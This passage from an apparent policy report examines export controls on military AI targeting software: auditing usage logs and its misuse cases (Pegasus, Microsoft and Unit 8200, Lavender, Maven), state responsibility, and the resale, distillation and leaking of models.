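The result holds only if auditors recognise every breach they read. If they recognise only half, reading 300 entries gives them a 78 percent chance of catching one. Auditors can easily spot a missing second source, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the object really was a rocket launcher, or whether an officer who approved it in 11 seconds gave it any thought. The log is therefore better evidence of whether officers followed the agreed procedure than of whether they hit the right targets.

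Rare breaches are also easy to miss. If one entry in 1,000 breaks the terms, a random sample of 300 has only a 26 percent chance of including a breach, and the auditor would need about 3,000 entries to reach 95 percent. Auditors can improve their chances by taking extra entries from the riskiest groups, such as very quick approvals or targets near a town. The inspector general did something similar in Ukraine, dividing part of the sample by type of equipment so that every type was included. If 300 random entries contain no breaches, the auditor can be fairly confident that breaches make up less than about 1 percent of the log, which could still mean several hundred a year.

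### The buyer's secrets

An army has good reasons to refuse inspectors access to its targeting software's log. The log would show where the army was looking, which sensors it relied on, how quickly it could respond and what it missed. An enemy could use the log to plan an attack. Even a friendly government might use it in a dispute over strategy or to bargain over the next sale, and the entries could become evidence in court. A missile's serial number reveals almost nothing by comparison, so it is consistent for an army to admit inspectors to its depots but not to its targeting cell.

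The army could easily reduce some of this risk by waiting six months before showing an entry and by removing exact coordinates and the names of sources. But if it removes too much, auditors can't verify the entries. For example, an auditor who can't see what the second source was has to take the army's word that there was one.

The army's own inspector could read the entries instead. The Pentagon already accepts this for encryption equipment. Under DSCA's rules, NATO, its member countries, Australia and New Zealand carry out the enhanced checks themselves and report under their own procedures. Ukraine's quarterly reports also show that a buyer can improve the records when foreign officials can't reach the front.

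Armies find it harder to judge their own conduct than to count their own equipment, and the war in Yemen is an example. The Saudi-led coalition had its own investigating team, set up with help from an American adviser. According to GAO, the team completed 219 investigations between October 2019 and March 2021 and publicised 48. Of those 48, it held the coalition responsible for civilian casualties in eight and for damage to civilian property in four. UN experts were troubled that the team so often blamed "technical error" with no apparent change in the coalition's procedures.

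The seller's government can make self-inspection more credible by choosing the sample. After the army deposits its latest fingerprint, American officials draw 300 entry numbers at random. The army's inspector reads those entries and reports only the number and type of breaches. This prevents the inspector from picking convenient entries and the army from altering entries after learning which ones were chosen.

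The inspector could still call a bad entry clean. A small team with members from both countries could reread 30 of the 300 entries inside the army's building and take no copies away. If the inspector had hidden three breaches, the team would have about a 27 percent chance of finding at least one. After four such audits with three hidden breaches in each, the chance would be about 72 percent. An inspector who cares about the army's reputation might find hiding breaches too risky.

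This arrangement seems a fair exchange for faster approval of updates when the buyer is a NATO army with independent inspectors and courts. A buyer with a poor record should have to let the joint team read the whole sample. NATO could supply a neutral team member when both governments belong to the alliance, although allies that share the same software might be reluctant to embarrass one another. The team would need people who understand both targeting and machine learning, and the monitoring offices have struggled to find enough staff for simpler work such as counting missiles.

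## Detecting misuse by the recipient

Auditing a log works only if the receiving army keeps one and lets an inspector read it. In the best-documented cases of misused surveillance and targeting software, no inspector had that access. Journalists, outside researchers and victims found the misuse, often years after it began.

### Three grades of misuse

Without an official American definition, "misuse" can cover three situations, and different people have grounds to object to each.

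| Grade | Example from the invented sale | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the sale's terms | The army trains the recognition model to mark armed people, which its agreement forbids | The seller's government, or only the company if the term is in a private contract |
| Breach of human rights law or the law of war | Officers approve marks on a road full of refugees without looking at the pictures | Other governments, courts and victims |
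| Lawful use that the seller's public would reject | The army strikes a launcher beside an apartment block, expecting civilian deaths that the law permits | Voters, employees and shareholders, with no legal claim |

A breach of the sale agreement can be harmless, as when an officer lends a password to a colleague in another unit. An army can also break the law of war without breaching the agreement, if the agreement lists only vehicle types and authorised users.

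A strike that hits the wrong people does not by itself prove a breach of the law of war. Armies must distinguish civilians from military targets and take all feasible precautions to limit civilian harm. Human Rights Watch (2025) raises both duties about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. An officer who checks carefully and still makes a mistake may have broken neither duty, so an investigator needs to know what the officer saw and how much time they had.

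The law of war also permits some attacks that commanders expect to kill civilians, if the expected deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. Many voters in the seller's country would set a different limit. Export officials can't call such a strike a violation, but they can weigh it when the buyer asks to buy something else.

### Tracing a strike back to the software

Suppose a recognition model mistakes irrigation pipes on the back of a truck for launch tubes, and the buyer's artillery destroys the truck and kills the driver. Investigators who reach the wreck may find a piece of the rocket with a part number that leads to its maker. They will find no trace of the model, and the driver's family would have no reason to suspect that software played any part.

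The army's own investigators would have more to work with, but the mistake could have entered at several points:

- The recognition model took the pipes for launch tubes.
- The platform linked the truck to a radio transmission from a different vehicle.
- The language model's summary left out that the score was barely above the threshold.
- The officer approved the target without opening the picture.
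- The artillery crew entered the wrong coordinates.

To tell these apart, the investigators need the original video, the weights and settings in use that day, and the screen as the officer saw it. If the army has since retrained the model and kept only the newest weights, nobody can rerun the old version. Joseph Chapa, a military ethicist and former officer, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that it can be hard to reconstruct how more complex systems reached a recommendation, and that small changes in input can produce substantially different outputs from statistical AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Even rerunning the right version on a compressed copy of the video therefore might not reproduce the mark.

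Even a complete record wouldn't establish whether the software caused the strike. If a drone operator had separately reported a launcher, the officer might have approved the strike without the software. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the same hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" and that the person who presses it may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

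A strike in Syria shows how long the software's role can stay hidden. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. A farm labourer named Barakat was driving home with two friends about 300 metres away. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Barakat lost his right arm, and both friends died.

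The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book about the programme. The known facts still don't establish a software error. Maven detected a vehicle, as its developers intended, and people decided to attack it.

### Pegasus

Pegasus is spyware that takes over a phone and can control its microphone and cameras. Its maker, the Israeli company NSO Group, says it sells only to vetted governments, for fighting crime and terrorism. Israel's defence ministry licenses the exports, so officials could assess each foreign customer before the sale.

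Outsiders discovered the abuse by examining phones. In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages with a link that promised secrets about torture in the country's prisons. He forwarded them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which traced the link to NSO. In 2019 WhatsApp sued the company for sending spyware through its servers to about 1,400 devices, as UC Davis School of Law's *NSO Group Loses Immunity Claim at the Ninth Circuit* recounts.

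The largest investigation, the Pegasus Project, followed in July 2021. Journalists in several countries worked from a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. Amnesty International's technicians examined 67 of the phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37. NSO denied that the list recorded its customers' targets, and the number of victims remained in dispute. The technical evidence from individual phones was much harder to dismiss.

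After these disclosures, in November 2021, the US Commerce Department put NSO and a second Israeli firm, Candiru, on its Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to send controlled goods to anyone on that list. Commerce said NSO's activities were "contrary to the national security or foreign policy interests of the United States", as quoted by Courthouse News. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press attributes the listing to customers' misuse of the products. The listing made it harder for NSO to buy American technology but did not forbid it to sell Pegasus.

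Israel could restrict the sales themselves. The Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported the same month that the defence ministry had cut the number of countries eligible to buy cyber tools from 102 to 37, removing Mexico, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, among others. In December the ministry required buyers to sign a more detailed declaration, under which criticism of a government does not count as terrorism.

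A list of trusted countries does little about misuse within them. The shorter list reportedly still included Spain, a NATO member. In April 2022 Citizen Lab reported that Pegasus had targeted or infected the phones of at least 63 people connected with Catalonia, mostly between 2017 and 2020. Spain's intelligence chief told a parliamentary committee that the service had spied on 18 people with court approval. The surveillance of those 18 may have been lawful even if much of the public rejected it, but the court approvals did not explain the other cases.

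NSO itself had some ability to detect abuse. TechCrunch reported in 2024, citing newly unsealed court documents, that the company had cut off ten customers for misusing Pegasus. No public evidence shows that Israel's export agency uncovered the major cases, although it may have investigated in secret.

The court cases continue. NSO first claimed immunity because it was working for foreign governments. A US appeals court rejected that claim in 2021, holding that sovereign immunity law protects only entities that meet its definition of a foreign state. According to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), the district court ruled for WhatsApp in late 2024, a jury awarded damages in 2025, and the judge issued a permanent injunction barring NSO from targeting WhatsApp. The judge also cut the award from about $168 million to about $4 million.

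NSO appealed in November 2025 and called the outcome "catastrophic" for the company (Smalley, *NSO seeks to overturn WhatsApp case*, 2025). A month later Judge Phyllis Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, finding that NSO had not made "a strong showing of likelihood of success" on liability (MLex, *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction*, 2025). In May 2026 eleven civil society groups filed an amicus brief in support of WhatsApp (Access Now, *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026). One of the groups, the Committee to Protect Journalists, said the brief was meant to protect encryption from Pegasus (CPJ, 2026).

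NSO confirmed in October 2025 that American investors had bought a controlling stake in the company, and said it remained under Israeli regulation. In June 2026 WhatsApp accused NSO of targeting WhatsApp users again and said it would ask a court to hold NSO in contempt, according to Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026). Citizen Lab researcher John Scott-Railton said the conduct was a reason to keep NSO under sanctions.

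Misuse of Pegasus spyware is easier to investigate than misuse of targeting software, because Pegasus leaves traces on the victim's phone and the victim can give the phone to an expert. In the hypothetical sale, almost all the evidence would be on the army's computers.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The supplier can also hold some of the evidence. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had stored a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. According to the article, which AURDIP reprinted as *'A million calls an hour'*, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won support for a segregated area within Azure, the company's cloud service.

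In May 2025 Microsoft reported on an earlier investigation, in which it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and engaged an outside firm (Microsoft, 2025). It found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

After the Guardian's article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence for parts of the reporting, concerning the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, 2025). Microsoft disabled specific cloud storage and AI subscriptions used by one unit, which Lawfare identifies as Unit 8200.

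The investigators looked at Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because company policy treats customer content as private. Microsoft had also said in May that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does in a government cloud run by other providers.

The two reviews suggest that a supplier's records can help confirm a report of misuse but probably won't reveal misuse on their own. An army's large storage bill has many innocent explanations, so it probably would not alarm anyone by itself. Once the journalists had reported what the files contained and where they were, similar records could help confirm the account. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments.

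Cutting off the services may have had little effect on the surveillance. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the cutoff caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, according to Manila Bulletin (2025). The military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the work to them. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026) mentions press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor.

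Covington's findings did not change between September and the end of its work. The Decoder criticises the final report because nobody had examined the contents of the military data, so the review couldn't establish whether the calls had helped anyone choose targets. The Associated Press had reported, in a story carried by Fortune, that the military could cross-check intelligence processed on Azure against its own AI targeting systems. In May 2026, EFF, a digital rights group, and four other organisations asked Microsoft to publish its findings, and Microsoft later published a summary.

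Microsoft also announced stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) describes another change, to the oversight of employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Such employees may learn what a customer is doing but be unable to tell headquarters. The six engineers in the invented sale could face the same conflict if the army clears them to see its secrets.

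Neither Smith's message nor the final summary mentions an export authority. Microsoft acted under its own terms of service, and the American catch-all rules on military users don't list Israel. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, alleging that Microsoft's processing of the calls had facilitated war crimes. The dispute reached that regulator because Microsoft's European headquarters are in Ireland.

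### Lavender

Lavender did not need an export licence because the Israeli military built it for itself. It is still one of the few AI-assisted targeting systems whose users have described the daily routine of using it.

In April 2024 +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The officers described a program that gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In the war's first weeks, they said, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved wide use of the lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90 percent were marked correctly. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

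The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack complied with international law.

If the 90 percent accuracy figure applied to all 37,000 people, the system wrongly marked about 3,700. That is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours.

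The six anonymous officers and the army they served in disagree most clearly about how officers used the output. A database that ranks suspects works as a target list if officers accept its rankings without much checking, even if its designers call it something else. Without access to a log of the officers' checks, the public has only these two conflicting accounts to rely on.

### Maven's first years in Somalia

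Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, tried to study AI targeting by counting reported deaths. Manson had reported that US forces introduced Maven's image-recognition software at a Somali airbase in December 2017, so Airwars compared the two years before that date with the two years after. It published the results with The Intercept on 18 November 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the main figures:

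| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Alleged strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The minimum toll was about 0.39 deaths per strike before Maven and 0.52 afterwards. At the earlier rate, the 153 strikes after Maven would have killed about 60 civilians.

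The difference between the two periods in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance, because only about nine of the earlier strikes (one in seven) did so.

Two other changes could each have raised the toll without any software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

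The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars couldn't compare AI-assisted strikes with unassisted ones from the same months. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This doesn't rule out a reduction, because nobody knows how many civilians the same campaign would have killed without Maven.

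According to Manson's book, the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. But developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, so these figures may not describe their performance there.

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to deterring war and protecting civilians, and that it had prepared the US military to win wars in a "responsible, precise" way. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept's article includes no response from the Pentagon.

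### The claim that precise software reduces harm

TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes civilian protection as a focus of Palantir's message. There is a serious argument that targeting software can protect civilians. Tired analysts working by hand also confuse farm trucks with rocket launchers, and software can compare every proposed target with a list of hospitals and schools or warn an officer that a picture is three weeks old. If a government withholds such a tool, its ally may go on fighting with worse information.

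The harm from mistaken strikes depends on how many strikes there are as well as how accurate each one is. Suppose an army working by hand attacks 20 targets a day and is wrong about 10 percent of them, which makes two mistaken strikes. With software, it attacks 100 a day and is wrong about 4 percent, which makes four. The number of mistakes doubles even though each strike is less likely to be one. The extra strikes might still shorten the war and save lives overall, but an accuracy figure in a sales brochure isn't enough to determine whether they do, and neither is a count of deaths alone.

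The exporter could at least test the claim about accuracy before delivery. It could give two groups of the buyer's officers the same time limit and the same archived cases, including many ordinary civilian vehicles, but let only one group use the software. If that group approves fewer of the civilian vehicles as targets while still finding the launchers, the company has evidence for its claim. Licensing officials could ask for the result along with the model's test scores.

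### When the supplier's government is responsible

If an allied army uses the software unlawfully, the seller's government may share responsibility under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted these articles in 2001. They are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as customary law in 2007.

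Under Article 16, a state that aids another state's wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also be wrongful for the aiding state. The Commission's commentary also requires that the aid contribute significantly to the act and that the aiding state intend to facilitate it. Lawyers disagree about whether the aiding state must want the violation or whether near-certain knowledge of it is enough.

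The sales route affects whether there is any state aid to judge. In a Foreign Military Sale, the US government supplies the software itself. In a licensed commercial sale, it grants a licence, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that counts as aid. If the software needs no licence, as with the basic platform in the invented sale, it is hard to identify anything the government did.

A government that supplies software may learn of misuse while it is still providing updates, whereas one that sold missiles may have nothing left to supply by then. Suppose an ally's army installs an American recognition model, and Washington has no reason at the time to expect unlawful strikes. Six months later, engineers tell the American embassy that officers are approving the targets the model marks without looking at them, and that the strikes keep hitting farmers. If the US government itself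 keeps supplying updates after that, it is giving new aid with that knowledge.

Awkwardly, a government that monitors its buyers closely is more likely to acquire the knowledge that makes it responsible under the rule. Some lawyers argue that deliberately avoiding the facts should count as knowledge, but the text of Article 16 doesn't settle the point.

Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for the conventions, may go further. The ICRC interprets it to mean that a government must not transfer weapons if the facts or the buyer's past conduct lead it to expect violations, and must do what it reasonably can to stop violations by others. The United States rejects a general duty to make other states comply. In April 2024 the International Court of Justice declined to order Germany to halt arms exports to Israel, but reminded all states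 of their obligations when they transfer arms to parties to a conflict.

Article 16 isn't limited to a list of weapons, so it can apply to software and training that the Arms Trade Treaty probably doesn't cover. A new treaty on autonomous weapons might not fill that gap. In November 2026, governments at a UN conference were deciding whether to begin negotiating one. Bot Mutiny reports that such a treaty would not cover target identification systems such as Maven, because the UN definition requires a single system to both select and strike a target.

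A government that believes precise software protects civilians could argue that supplying it helps ensure respect for the law of war. That argument would be much stronger if the government had also required logs and checked whether mistakes became less common after the software was delivered.

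## Preventing resale, leaks and copying

In the invented sale, only the NATO army has agreed to follow the conditions and keep logs. A neighbouring army, a drone maker or a Russian intelligence officer who obtains a copy of the recognition model has made no such commitment. The United States tries to prevent this by requiring consent for onward transfers and by claiming authority over some foreign products that depend on American parts or know-how.

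### When the buyer needs consent

The Code of Federal Regulations requires the State Department's written approval before anyone passes a munitions-list item to a user, use or destination not stated in the export licence. The army could apply for that approval itself, since the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) allows requests from foreign as well as American parties.

The rule on showing technical data to foreign programmers applies to the army as well as the company. If the army shows the signals module's data to a programmer who also holds Brazilian citizenship, that counts as a reexport to Brazil under the State Department's definitions, and the army needs approval unless an exemption applies.

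The sales route affects how much of the package these rules cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes items that the US government sells through a Foreign Military Sale, because the Arms Export Control Act governs them. If the army bought the whole package that way, it would need US consent even to lend the ordinary data-fusion platform to a neighbour, while a bank that bought the same platform from the company would face only Commerce's much lighter rules.

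### Foreign products with American content

The State Department's controls still apply when someone builds a listed item into a foreign product, which exporters call the "see-through rule". The department repeated in guidance of October 2020 that its controls do not "disappear simply because the defense article" has become part of something else, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020). Any amount of ITAR-controlled content is enough to trigger the rule, as Global Sanctions explains. If the recognition model is on the munitions list and a local manufacturer installs it in a $5 million drone, selling the drone to Chile needs American permission, even if the model accounts for 1 percent of the price.

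Such a strict rule can drive customers away. Some European arms makers advertise products as "ITAR-free", meaning that the US government cannot veto their resale. An ally that expects to export its own drones has a good reason to choose a French recognition model over an American one.

Commerce's rules are looser. They generally don't cover a foreign product if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent if it is going to a country such as Cuba or Iran. But if the product is going to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, any amount of content from the 600 series, Commerce's list of military items, brings it under the rules. If the army's software house wrote a $10 million program that included $2 million of American 600-series code, it could sell the program to Morocco without Commerce's permission, because the code makes up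 only 20 percent of the value, but it would need permission to sell it to China.

For drones and other hardware that come with American software, the thresholds cover only the least sensitive software. The exporter has to assess any other software separately, so a small piece of 600-series code inside an expensive drone can still need a licence.

Commerce can also control a foreign product with no American content, through its foreign direct product rules. The rule for the 600 series applies when three things are true:

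- The product is the direct result of using American 600-series software or technology.
- The product itself fits a 600-series entry.
- The product is going to one of a group of countries that includes China and Russia but no NATO member.

### Retrained, distilled and rebuilt models

These rules work fairly well for a drone, whose maker can list its parts, but are much harder to apply to an AI model that the army has changed.

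Retraining adjusts the American weights, so the State Department has a strong argument that the result is still the American defence article in altered form, although its regulations don't mention retraining. The agreement for the engineers' work would also restrict transfers of anything the army produces from the exported data.

If Commerce controlled the model instead, the answer could depend on how the exporter calculates the model's value. Suppose the army paid $12 million for the model and spent $1 million retraining it. Measured by cost, the new model would be 92 percent American. If the army spent $40 million collecting and labelling pictures, the American share would fall to 23 percent, just below the threshold. Exporters have to record how they reached their figures. Commerce accepts values based on either market prices or costs, but neither method measures how much of the model's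 skill came from the original weights.

Distillation leaves even less to measure. The army runs its own pictures through the American model, records the marks and trains a new network to produce the same marks. The new network contains none of the original's weights. The army may already have the training data it needs. If the log used for inspection also stores the pictures, the army gains 73,000 marked examples a year, with officers' corrections attached.

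The student contains no American weights, so the see-through rule and the content thresholds give little basis for controlling it. State could still rely on the clause about articles produced from exported data. Commerce could call the student a direct product of the American model. The army could answer that the model directly produced only the marks, and that the army's own training software produced the student. Neither department has written a rule that settles this.

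A rebuilt model is one the army trains from scratch on its own pictures and labels. American law does not control it unless the army used American technical data, tools or engineers to build it.

| What the army does | State's rules | Commerce's content thresholds | Commerce's direct product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains the American weights | Probably still apply | Depend on how the army values its own work | Could apply to 600-series models going to China or Russia |
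| Distils a student model | Arguable, mainly through the agreement | Probably nothing to count | Arguable |
| Rebuilds without American help | Don't apply | Nothing to count | Doesn't apply |

Commerce's rescinded AI Diffusion Rule included a direct product rule that expressly covered foreign models "further trained or modified" by fine-tuning or other techniques. Coverage depended on whether the model came from a facility with certain advanced chips, so nobody had to calculate the American share of the weights. But, like the rest of the control on model weights, it would not have covered a vehicle-detection model.

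Commerce can also choose not to apply its minimum-content thresholds. Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 control on chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies as, in effect, a see-through rule with no minimum content. Commerce could apply the same kind of rule to retrained targeting models, but it would first need a control-list entry that describes them.

The company's best protection against distillation is a contract term that forbids the army to train other models on the American model's outputs. Proving a breach would be hard but possible. For example, if the American model tends to mistake irrigation pipes for launch tubes and the army's supposedly independent model makes the same unusual mistake in the same pictures, the company has good reason to ask where the training labels came from.

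### Phalcon and Harpy

In the late 1990s Israel Aircraft Industries, a state-owned company, agreed to fit its Phalcon early-warning radar to a Russian-built aircraft for China. The deal was worth about $250 million, with options for more aircraft. The Phalcon tracks planes over a wide area and helps commanders direct fighters. American officials feared that China would use it against Taiwan and any American forces that came to its defence.

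Israel maintained that the Phalcon radar it was selling to China was its own technology. If so, the United States could not block the sale by refusing to approve the transfer of American components, and had to use political pressure instead. Members of Congress threatened to cut aid, and Prime Minister Ehud Barak cancelled the sale in July 2000, during the Camp David peace talks. Israel later paid China compensation, which press reports put at about $350 million. In 2004 Israel sold the Phalcon to India, and the United States did not veto the sale.

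The second dispute was over servicing weapons that Israel had already delivered. The Harpy is a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Israel had sold Harpys to China in the 1990s, and in 2004 China sent some back for work that Israel called routine maintenance but American officials believed was an upgrade. The Pentagon suspended cooperation with Israel on several projects until the two governments reached an understanding in August 2005, and Israel's present export control law followed in 2007.

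A disagreement like the one over the Harpy would be worse with software. Inspectors can open a drone and see whether it has a new sensor, but a single routine-looking software update could both correct a fault and add a type of target. Washington's success also strained relations with a close partner. It can accept that strain over an early-warning aircraft, but hardly every time an ally shares a retrained model.

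China responded by developing its own early-warning aircraft, the KJ-2000, on the same Russian airframe, and had it in service within a decade. American pressure therefore delayed China and made it spend more money, but did not permanently deny it the capability.

### The Aegis leak

Japan is one of the few countries to which the United States has sold Aegis, the combat system that connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. In early 2007 Japanese police were investigating the immigration status of a navy petty officer's Chinese wife. When they searched the couple's home, they found files of secret Aegis data that he was not authorized to have.

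Investigators traced the files to a lieutenant commander who had worked on naval software. He had sent them to an instructor at a naval school in 2002, apparently as teaching material, and sailors then copied them from one another. A court gave him a suspended prison sentence in 2008. Investigators did not publicly establish that the files reached a foreign government.

No buyer assessment would have prevented this leak, because Japan was a reliable ally with good reason to protect Aegis, and the officer doesn't seem to have meant to help anyone but a colleague. The files circulated for more than four years before police found them by accident. The two governments were already discussing an agreement on protecting each other's military secrets. The leak made it more urgent, and they signed it in August 2007.

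Model weights would be just as easy to pass around. A recognition model with 100 million weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes, which an ordinary office network can copy in 16 seconds. An instructor who wants to show a class how the model works would have the same motive as the Japanese officer.

The seller can make casual copying harder by encrypting the weights so that they run only on machines with a particular hardware key. It can also mark each customer's copy, for example by training the model to give an odd answer to a few secret test pictures. If a stolen model turns up elsewhere and gives one customer's odd answers, the seller knows whose copy it came from. Retraining may weaken the mark, and finding the source doesn't recover the copies.

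### Project Raven

Some of the most valuable things in an intelligence sale can leak without anyone transferring a file. The best example is Project Raven, a clandestine unit that helped the United Arab Emirates spy on its enemies. Reuters first reported the unit's existence, according to Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*.

The work began at CyberPoint, a US company that the State Department had licensed to provide cyber services to the Emirati government. Many of CyberPoint's team had worked for American intelligence agencies. In late 2015 and early 2016 the Emirati government moved the contracts to DarkMatter, an Emirati competitor. The State Department's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023) to Marc Baier, one of CyberPoint's managers, describes how DarkMatter offered the company's American managers higher pay to join because it lacked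 the expertise to hack into computers and phones. Those who accepted kept working for the same government, in the same building and at the same terminals.

The licence did not cover them after they moved. CyberPoint's employees and lawyers had warned Baier that he would need his own approval from the State Department to keep providing these services, but he never sought it. Between 2016 and 2019 he was the senior American in the new group. He created "zero-click" systems, which could break into tens of millions of devices without any action by their owners. The group took information from thousands of targets around the world.

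In September 2021 Baier and two other former employees of the US intelligence community or military, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, made a deferred prosecution agreement. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file charges but drop them if the defendants meet certain terms. The three agreed to:

- pay $1,685,000 between them, of which ITPro's *DoJ fines former intel operatives who provided hacker-for-hire services to UAE* puts Baier's share at $750,000
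- cooperate with investigators
- accept limits on their future work, as HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68M Hacking* reports
- cut all ties with Emirati intelligence and law enforcement agencies

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *3 former U.S. officials charged in United Arab Emirates hacking scheme* reports that the agreement lasts three years. The State Department separately barred Baier for three years from any trade covered by its arms regulations, after which he would have to apply for reinstatement. He admitted the facts in the criminal case but settled with the State Department without admitting or denying its allegations.

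Lawfare notes that the Justice Department had never before charged hacking as a violation of the arms regulations, and calls this kind of agreement "extraordinarily lenient". The leniency matters for deterrence because an engineer might reasonably risk a fine and a few years of restrictions for several years of high pay. The State Department had also concluded that it would have refused a licence for some of the work, so the men gained something they could not have obtained legally.

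The case also shows how broadly State interprets Category XI(b), the munitions-list entry on intelligence software. In its letter to Baier, State applied the entry's words about the electromagnetic spectrum to systems for hacking phones and computers. If that interpretation is correct, a company that analyses phone data for an allied intelligence service will find it harder to argue that its software is not on the list. Because Baier settled, no judge ruled on State's interpretation.

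### Five ways the software can spread

A licence can do a good deal about some of the ways in which software spreads, and nothing about others.

| Route | What a licence can do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights | Require encryption, marked copies and few administrators | A thief or careless insider doesn't ask permission |
| Allies share a network | Name the countries and units that may use the software | Staff may add users faster than officials approve them |
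| Engineers leave | Require Americans to get new approval for controlled work | It can't erase what foreign staff have learned |
| The buyer exports its own products | Require consent if they contain listed software | A distilled or rebuilt model may fall outside the rules |
| A rival develops its own system | Nothing, if the rival uses foreign or openly published models | The seller has no connection with the rival |

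The export definitions don't clearly cover remote use of software on a shared network. If a neighbour's officer visits the army's headquarters and uses the signals module there, the user has changed within the same country, which the State Department calls a retransfer. If she logs in from her own capital, the module stays where it is, and only her pictures or radio recordings and the module's results cross the border. That doesn't clearly fit the definition of a reexport, which involves sending the defence article itself or releasing technical data. The wider rule on users, uses and destinations not stated in the licence probably still requires approval. The easiest solution is for the licence application to name every country that will use the network. NATO could do this for its 32 members more easily than an army that shares software informally with a neighbour could.

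The limits on what engineers can do after they leave depend heavily on their nationality. If one of the six engineers in the invented sale is American and leaves to join the buyer's national arms company, she needs State Department approval before working on a listed system there, as Baier did. A German colleague who makes the same move can't take controlled technical data with him, but he can use his general skill in choosing training pictures, and the American rules on defence services may not apply to him. The same is true of the army's own staff, whom the engineers taught for a year. The company can lower the risk by dividing the work so that only a small team sees both the signals library and the code that uses it.

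A rival can develop its own system without access to the American product. It can start from a model whose weights anyone may download, even an American one, because Commerce's rules also exempt published software.

### Whether rivals can build the same thing anyway

Critics of export controls often argue that restricting software is pointless if a rival can build it itself. They are right about much of the $90 million package, since the recognition model's basic design is in textbooks and the language model has many substitutes.

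The argument is much weaker when the software's skill comes from scarce military data. A general vision model may have been trained on millions of pictures of trucks, but perhaps no infrared pictures of a particular rocket launcher under a camouflage net in snow. The signals library is even scarcer, because someone had to record foreign military radios over many years, often from aircraft and ships near a hostile coast, and work out which device sent each transmission. An open-weight model gives a rival a good starting point for training on such data, but the rival still has to obtain the data.

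A stolen copy of the recognition model might be of little use to a large rival such as Russia for choosing targets. Russia has recorded years of its own drone video in Ukraine, much of it showing Western vehicles, and it has little need for an American model to recognise its own launchers.

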